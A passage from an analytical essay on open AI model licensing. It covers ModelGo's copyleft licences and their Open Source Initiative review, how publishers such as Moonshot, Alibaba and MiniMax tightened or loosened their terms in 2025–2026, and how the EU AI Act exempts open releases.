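ModelGo's copyleft licence is the strongest for a laboratory that wants to get back improvements to its model, because it is the only finished licence that would require anyone hosting the model to hand over the weights, even if they hadn't changed them.

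### The company under ModelGo's April 2026 text

If the laboratory had released its model under MG-BY-SA, the company would have to give its customers the fine-tuned weights under the same licence, provided the definition of hosting covers fine-tunes. A download link would presumably be enough. Any customer could then publish the weights or start a rival service. The company could keep its support records private and still charge for its servers.

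An adapter wouldn't help the company. Under the GPL, it could argue that an adapter isn't a work based on the model, because the GPL's test depends on copyright. But MG-BY-SA covers all "improvements" to the model, and a file trained to make the model better at support questions is an improvement in the ordinary sense. The company would also be hosting the laboratory's original weights, which the definition of hosting does name.

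A company that buys a ready-made fine-tune from an independent seller and hosts it also has the usual duties under MG-BY-SA. The seller has to license the fine-tune to the company on the same terms, so the company is hosting licensed materials. The AGPL leaves a gap here, since the company itself has modified nothing.

The company still has three options. It could leave the weights alone and improve the service with hidden instructions and a search through its records. It would then have to give customers the laboratory's model and notices, but its own additions aren't obviously changes to the model. It could also run the model privately and sell finished reports, since the duty to provide weights applies to people who distribute models, not text. Or it could get the weights from somebody who had removed the licence, then argue that it never agreed to any terms and that copyright doesn't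 cover the weights.

The strongest clause would stop the company's business, selling subscriptions to a fine-tuned model, if the company complies or gets caught. It would not stop every business built on the same model.

### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative's reviewers did not object to the hosting clause as such. In the thread on MG-BY-OS, Josh Berkus (2025) noted that the clause works like the AGPL's and called the text "a good start on a copyleft model license". He objected to the licence's rules on governing law because together they would have made people everywhere follow the law of Singapore, a requirement that probably discriminates against some of them.

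Pamela Chestek (2025), an open-source lawyer, found ambiguities that she considered fatal. It was unclear whether the licence could apply to a model released without its code. The licence also reserved database rights. Under one theory those rights protect models, so a laboratory might have withheld the permission to copy that it meant to give. Duan and colleagues had scored the first version of MG-BY-OS 4 out of 4 for clarity, against 2.5 for GPL-3.0 and 1.5 for the MIT licence. Their score measures whether a licence deals with subjects such as remote access and distillation, not whether two lawyers would read the text the same way.

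The reviewers continued to object to the terms on outputs. Carlo Piana, in *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, thought that the notice on datasets alone kept the licence from being open source. In June 2025, Duan narrowed the definition of derivatives to models meant to imitate the original's behaviour. In October Piana (2025), in *[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0*, was still "not inclined to approve" the copyleft version.

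Chestek thought that Duan's narrower definition made things worse, because copyright leaves people free to make a model that behaves like another without copying it. She concluded that such a condition breaks criterion 9 of the Open Source Definition, on restricting other software, and Piana agreed that the stricter licences failed. Her copyright argument is strong, but criterion 9 applies less clearly, because it concerns software distributed alongside the licensed program and a distilled model is usually distributed separately. Still, most people who use the term "open source" would be surprised by an open-source licence that claimed rights over independent work.

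Duan's best reply is about fairness. Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using its output to improve other models, but anyone may distil an open model into a proprietary one without giving credit, as Duan wrote in February 2025. He also feared that heavy distillation would push publishers from open releases towards service contracts that forbid it. Berkus called this a very important question and acknowledged that it might be impossible to solve because of the limits of copyright in outputs.

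In December 2025, Duan accepted that an open-source licence shouldn't govern distillation and removed distilled models from the definition of derivatives. He also withdrew MG-BY-SA, because he couldn't identify a clear gap for it to fill and Piana had raised doubts about its "preferred form" wording. When he posted the version with Extracted Models in April 2026, he conceded that it didn't fit the Open Source Definition.

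Two ModelGo licences, MG0 and MG-BY, remained under review. MG0 has almost no conditions and MG-BY requires attribution, but neither requires anyone to share an improved model. McCoy Smith (2026), writing for the Initiative's licensing committee in August, told Duan that both were on the agenda for the Board's meeting of 24 September. Even if the Board approves them, the Initiative will not have approved a copyleft licence written for models. MG-BY would make it harder to hide a base model, because it treats hosting as distribution and a host must therefore pass on the notices.

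Duan now seems content with permissive terms. During the debate on OpenMDW, he imagined 99% of the world's models under a single licence and thought the MIT licence would be fine, even if proprietary software benefited from it without giving anything back. He objected to OpenMDW because it would make copyright holders choose between suing and using AI. According to McCoy Smith, whom Fontana (2026) quotes in the same debate, the Initiative tests AI licences against both the Open Source Definition and its newer Open Source AI Definition.

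A laboratory can still use MG-BY-SA without anyone's approval. It would have to stop calling the model open source, and some companies that accept only approved licences would avoid the model. These drawbacks may be acceptable to a laboratory that cares more about getting improvements back than about the label.

### Licences that can't be combined

Both MG-BY-SA and the GPL require derivatives to stay under the original licence, so a company that merged an MG-BY-SA model with a GPL model couldn't lawfully distribute the result. The GPL and the AGPL avoid this conflict with each other because each has a clause that allows the combination. MG-BY-SA has no such clause, and the drafters of a new copyleft licence can't add one to the GPL.

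Licence terms can conflict even within the ModelGo family. MG-BY-OS requires a model to remain available for commercial use, which the non-commercial version, MG-BY-NC-OS, forbids. The lists of forbidden uses in OpenRAIL-M also conflict with the GPL, which doesn't allow further restrictions.

Concern about incompatible licence terms also shaped the ModelGo text. Duan wanted MG-BY-OS to require that code released with a model carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, which would have brought it closer to the Open Source AI Definition. His lawyers opposed this because the terms might conflict.

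Duan replies that the present situation is no better, because publishers already put software and Creative Commons licences on models that those licences don't suit. That is true, but adding another incompatible copyleft licence doesn't fix that. The drafters could do more by explicitly letting people release a combined model under the GPL or AGPL. Some hosts would then use plain GPL-3.0 to escape the hosting clause, but the drafters could allow only the AGPL, which would keep most of the protection.

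### Use that nobody can see

No clause helps a laboratory that doesn't know its model is in use. This objection applies to every proposal that covers hosting, and a stricter clause gives a dishonest host more to gain by hiding its use of the model.

Duan proposes requiring notices. He cites Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 without saying so at launch, and the many datasets on Hugging Face published without naming the model that generated them. A notice that follows the data would let an honest developer learn which terms apply, which matters because many breaches are probably careless rather than deliberate. Requiring notices would also make leaving one out a breach in itself, so an employee or former partner who knows the truth would have something simple to report.

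Notices do little against a company that lies. None of the texts gives the laboratory a right to inspect a host's servers, and few people would download a model whose licence did. The finished proposals also place almost no limits on purely internal use. OpenRAIL-M's forbidden uses apply inside a company too, but nobody has to disclose a model that stays there.

### Publishers who can't release their data

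Mixed training data is a bigger problem for CCAI than for the other licences. A developer whose training set combines CCAI code with customer records or licensed books can't lawfully publish all of it, so the safe course is to leave the CCAI code out. This protects programmers who don't want closed companies to use their work, but it also shuts out an honest laboratory that would publish everything it could.

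MG-BY-OS avoids the difficulty by leaving data out, so recipients get a model they can adapt but can't rebuild or fully inspect. The Note instead requires a distributor who can't share some of the data to provide everything else and record what is missing and why. For a ready-made model from another developer, the distributor must identify the model precisely and document its own changes.

Under that rule, the company with the support records would publish its fine-tuning code and a description of the records, perhaps covering the kinds of question, the languages and the cleaning steps. Someone with similar records could then repeat the work. A competitor without such records would gain little from the description and much more from the weights, which the Note also requires the company to publish. inno3 has revised the draft after comments from the Free Software Foundation and lawyers in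 the Free Software Foundation Europe's network. It plans to try the Note on Hermine, a licence-compliance tool it helps maintain, but Hermine doesn't contain a model yet.

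## How publishers respond, and the effect on open release

Hardly any publishers of popular models use terms that require companies to share their improvements. Chae and colleagues found that, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, 61.4% had permissive licences, 21.2% had a policy that forbids certain uses, as Meta's Llama models do, and 15% had no stated licence. That leaves about a dozen models for every other kind of licence, including copyleft.

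*License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, covers the whole site, which held about 2.9 million models in May 2026. Almost 70% of them carried no licence. Of the nearly one million that did, more than two-thirds had one approved by the Open Source Initiative, and Apache-2.0 was about two and a half times as common as MIT. RedMonk counted labels, and it warns that some are wrong. Developers sometimes train a model using Llama and then label it Apache-2.0, which offers rights the developers don't have.

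A company that wants to sell a closed product is better off using one of the many permissively licensed models, because it has no clear permission to use unlicensed ones.

### What publishers do about closed reuse

A publisher can let other companies close its model and still earn money in other ways, such as by selling access. On 13 August 2026, DeepSeek released new weights for V4-Pro under the MIT licence and raised its own access prices. The peak price for generated text rose from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens, according to Zhou Yixiao (2026), in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* ("Open-source models no longer want everyone to use them free"), on the Chinese site Huxiu. In leaked notes from a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that other companies hosting the model couldn't match DeepSeek's costs. The higher price makes it easier for those hosts to profit, so his argument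 may no longer hold.

Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has used the MIT licence for its main models since GLM-4.5. Its 2025 revenue was 724 million yuan, of which 534 million came from installing models on customers' premises and the rest from selling access. In early 2026 it raised its access prices by 83%, and usage still rose by 400%. Demand for AI was growing quickly anyway, so the licence may not explain much of the increase in usage, but Zhipu was still able to charge for models whose weights it gave away.

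Other publishers ask the largest users for credit or payment. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 required only credit. The company released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the model's page, *Kimi-K3*, adds a condition for companies that sell "Model as a Service", meaning they give outsiders access to a model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $20 million in any 12 months, it needs a separate agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

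The threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. In Zhou Yixiao's comparison, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting models needs no agreement, while a cloud company earning billions needs one even if it has only just begun to offer K3. Read literally, the clause would also require the cloud company to ask permission to put K3 inside its accounting software.

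MiniMax, also Chinese, went further in April 2026 and banned any commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission. In *license*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a developer asked whether using the model to help write a commercial application would count as commercial use. Developers who are unsure will probably pick another model.

Ultralytics and Albumentations combine the AGPL with a paid licence for customers who want closed products. This works only if the publisher owns the rights in everything it licenses, because it can't sell exceptions to the licence on other people's work. Customers must also believe that the AGPL binds them, which is more plausible for a software library than for a weights file released on its own.

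A publisher can also keep all or part of its best version private. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released weights for a model of its largest "Max" class for the first time. The published 2.4-trillion-parameter model accepts only text. Customers who want image input or the official built-in tools must buy access to Qwen3.8-Max, the version on Alibaba's servers. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B has no such split, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

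### Changes of terms in 2025 and 2026

Since early 2025, some publishers have moved towards more open licences and others towards more restrictive ones. The table lists releases whose terms require some companies to get a separate licence. The details come from the publishers' licence texts, except for three models. Willison (2026) quotes the Devstral 2 terms in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, and Zhou Yixiao describes the terms for Qwen3.8-Max and M2.7.

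| Release | Date | Who needs a separate licence | Revenue that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2, from the French company Mistral | December 2025 | Any company with revenue above $20 million a month | The whole company's |
| MiniMax M2.7 | April 2026 | Anyone who uses it commercially | None |
| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | Sellers of products that earn more than $20 million a year | The products' |
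| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Hosting businesses above $20 million in 12 months | The company's and its affiliates' |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Hosting and work-assistant businesses above $50 million in 12 months | The company's and its affiliates' |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 | Any hosting or work-assistant business | None |

MiniMax relaxed its terms within about two months, after developers complained about M2.7. A small company that sells a product built on M3 only has to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax one notice. DeepSeek replaced its own licence with the MIT licence in March 2025. Nvidia announced on 28 May 2026 that future models in four of its families would use the permissive OpenMDW licence, according to OpenMDW.

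Alibaba has changed its licence terms more than once. In 2023 it required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to apply for permission, and it later released many models under Apache-2.0. It still uses that licence for Qwen3.8-27B. For its newest experimental model, Flash-Next, any company with an "AI Work Assistant" business, meaning a product mainly for coding or office work, must get a separate licence. Alibaba gives its own Qoder and QwenWork as examples of such products.

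Moonshot's definition of hosting excludes end-user products that use the model only within specific features. That exclusion probably covers a customer-support tool, so the company with the support records could fine-tune K3, sell subscriptions and keep the new weights private. Qwen's definition has no such exclusion. A support tool isn't a work assistant, but customers who type their own questions arguably control the inputs, so the company might need permission for Flash-Next even if it earns very little.

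Software companies went through the same cycle earlier. Zhou Yixiao notes that MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp have all changed their licences since 2018 because cloud companies were hosting their products without paying them. Willison records that the database company Redis returned to open source by adopting the AGPL in May 2025, and that Elastic had made a similar return the year before.

### Copies already released

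A publisher can put its next model under stricter terms, but it usually can't recall copies it has already licensed. Apache-2.0 describes its permission as irrevocable, as does GPL-3.0 for anyone who keeps to the conditions. The MIT licence doesn't use the word, and a publisher might argue that it can withdraw a permission it gave for free. A court would probably be reluctant to let it withdraw permission from a company that had built a product on the model. Anyone with an old copy can also pass it on under the old terms.

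Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, describe Meta's Llama licence as explicitly revocable, although it only lets Meta end the agreement with someone who breaches it. They also point out that companies such as Meta can stop releasing models or tighten future licences whenever they like.

The date of a licence change can decide which terms apply. In *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a participant says that the M2.7 repository originally contained a proper open licence, which MiniMax replaced moments before the release. If nobody could download the weights before then, the earlier licence granted no one any rights, but someone who had obtained a copy under it would have a fair claim to keep using that copy.

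However, old copies lose value quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones and describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle. Cursor could build Composer 2.5 on the January version of Kimi, but a company that avoids K3's terms for two years will be selling a product built on an outdated model, unless it switches to a competing model under the MIT licence.

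### Whether closing harms open release

People who object to closing open models argue that companies keep their improvements private and don't credit the publishers, who release less because they get so little in return.

Companies do keep improvements to themselves. Cursor's Composer 2 scored far above Kimi K2.5 on Cursor's own benchmark, and only Cursor and its partners have the new weights. Tan and colleagues describe another loss, which no copyleft licence addresses. Whoever hosts a model keeps the data on what people ask it and where it fails, and can use this to train the next version. Even if the support company gave every customer the weights, it would learn from every conversation with them and the laboratory would learn nothing.

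But many developers do publish their improved models. Alibaba says others have derived more than 300,000 models from Qwen, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. Nobody can count the private models, so it is impossible to know whether they are more numerous or better than the public ones. Some private models also wouldn't exist under stricter terms, because a company that had to share its fine-tuned model with competitors might never pay for the fine-tuning. The original laboratory still has everything it released and misses out only on improvements that a permissive licence never required others to share.

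The loss of credit is better documented, in the Cursor case and in the audits of missing notices. Publishers who want credit can ask for more than a notice in a text file, as Moonshot, MiniMax and Qwen now do. But Moonshot's K3 licence excuses anyone who gets the model through one of its "certified inference partners" from displaying the model's name. Under such a clause, Cursor would not have had to name Kimi in its editor if Moonshot had certified Fireworks.

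There is little evidence that publishers release less because others can close or sell their models. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) describes a surge of openness this year. Moonshot published the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in July, and Alibaba opened its Max class in August. Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks. It also found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Developers may be withholding this information out of caution about competitors, but they also withhold data because of copyright claims.

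Publishers have tightened their terms instead, and their choice of terms suggests that withheld improvements are not their main grievance. If they were, some publisher would probably have adopted a clause like ModelGo's, but none of the licences in the table requires anyone to share an improved model. Moonshot and Qwen even exempt purely internal use, where private improvements are hardest to see. The two publishers are trying to limit companies that sell access to the same model and, in Qwen's case, companies that compete with Alibaba's coding and office products.

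Many publishers want their models adopted, even by companies that share nothing. Moonshot congratulated Cursor once the origin of Cursor's model was public. Alibaba advertises its download totals, although sources disagree on what they measure. eWeek gives 3 billion as the total for the Qwen family, while *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026) gives it as a six-month figure from Hugging Face, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use the models, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Still, a lead that large is useful to Alibaba, which sells cloud services.

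Restrictions can reduce a model's adoption. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's licence was becoming a liability because it was just limiting enough to make people choose one of Llama's new competitors. K3 has fared better so far. On the day its weights came out, he counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. Most charged the same as Moonshot.

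Adoption hasn't yet produced much licence revenue. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's view that Chinese laboratories could charge cloud platforms for hosting their weights. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls Moonshot's threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. That may be true in the United States, but SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of model access, earned only about $7.7 million in 2025. DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, has confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. According to a Reuters report cited by Zhou Yixiao, Moonshot was also negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google in August, and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Those talks were at an early stage, so the terms had mostly led hosts to negotiate.

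### Publicity and the courts

Publishers of open weights have rarely tested their terms in court. Chae and colleagues note that these publishers often have no practical way to detect a breach, unlike companies that keep their models on their own servers. Some also have no clear right to enforce their terms, since it is uncertain whether copyright covers weights. Public criticism of a breach doesn't require any such right.

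Public embarrassment also works faster than a lawsuit. Cursor admitted to using Kimi soon after the launch and openly named the base model for its next release. Stockfish's developers took 16 months to settle their lawsuit against ChessBase, but they won binding promises about its future products. Embarrassment may lead a company to credit the base model in a blog post, but it is unlikely to make the company publish its weights.

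Publicity works only if someone finds a trace of the model and the company cares what developers think. It can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Critics accused Cursor of breaking a ban on commercial use that the Kimi licence didn't contain. Developers can put the same pressure on publishers, as they did with MiniMax over M2.7.

A large host may comply with a licence mainly to keep access to the publisher's next model. DigitalOcean's chief executive told Reuters that its payments to Moonshot cover help with running the model and early access to the next generation. A host that ignored the K3 licence could expect to get neither, even if copyright does not protect the weights.

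Partnerships of this kind can leave customers with fewer rights than people who download the weights. Databricks, a data company that offers Kimi models on its platform, calls them proprietary in its terms and forbids customers to use them or their output to build competing models. The public K3 licence contains no such ban. A company that wants to distil Kimi and is small enough to need no agreement would do better to host the weights itself.

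### The EU AI Act's exemption

The EU's AI Act gives publishers one legal reason to choose an open licence by exempting open releases from some of the duties it puts on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. It must also write technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model, unless it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and details of the architecture and use. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* adds that an open-source provider from outside the EU needn't appoint a representative there.

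A publisher can qualify for the EU's open source exemptions for general-purpose AI models even if its licence lets people put modified versions on proprietary terms, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains. The European Commission's guidelines also accept a licence that requires later copies to keep the same terms, so MIT, Apache-2.0 and the GPL can all qualify. A licence can't qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. The revenue thresholds for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max look like the same kind of restriction. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* lists the absence of monetisation as another condition, so a laboratory that sells exceptions to the AGPL might not qualify.

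Moonshot and Alibaba probably lose very little by giving up the exemption, which is worth more to a smaller laboratory. Models that pose a "systemic risk" don't qualify for it under any licence, and the Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The largest open-weight models are probably near or above that threshold.

If a company closes its version of an exempt model, the laboratory that released the original keeps its exemption because that release remains open. Whether the company needs an exemption depends on how much it changed the model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few years of support records uses a tiny fraction of that, so it wouldn't be a provider and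 could close its version without losing an exemption under Article 53.

Cursor says its own training accounted for about three-quarters of the computing behind Composer 2, roughly three times what went into the base model and far above the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor is probably its provider and must supply the documentation. Keeping the weights on its own servers wouldn't exempt it, because the Act's recitals count access through an interface as putting a model on the market. Publishing the weights under the MIT licence might not exempt it either, if the model is large enough to count as a systemic risk.

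For a company above the one-third threshold but below the systemic-risk line, closing the model means writing the documentation and, if it is based outside Europe, appointing a representative. That is a modest burden for a company that expects to profit from keeping its weights private. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the EU's AI Office uses them when it enforces the Act. Some publishers prefer to stay out of Europe. MiniMax's licence for its video model H3 excludes the EU and Britain, mainly because their regulation is still changing, and organisations there must ask MiniMax for permission.
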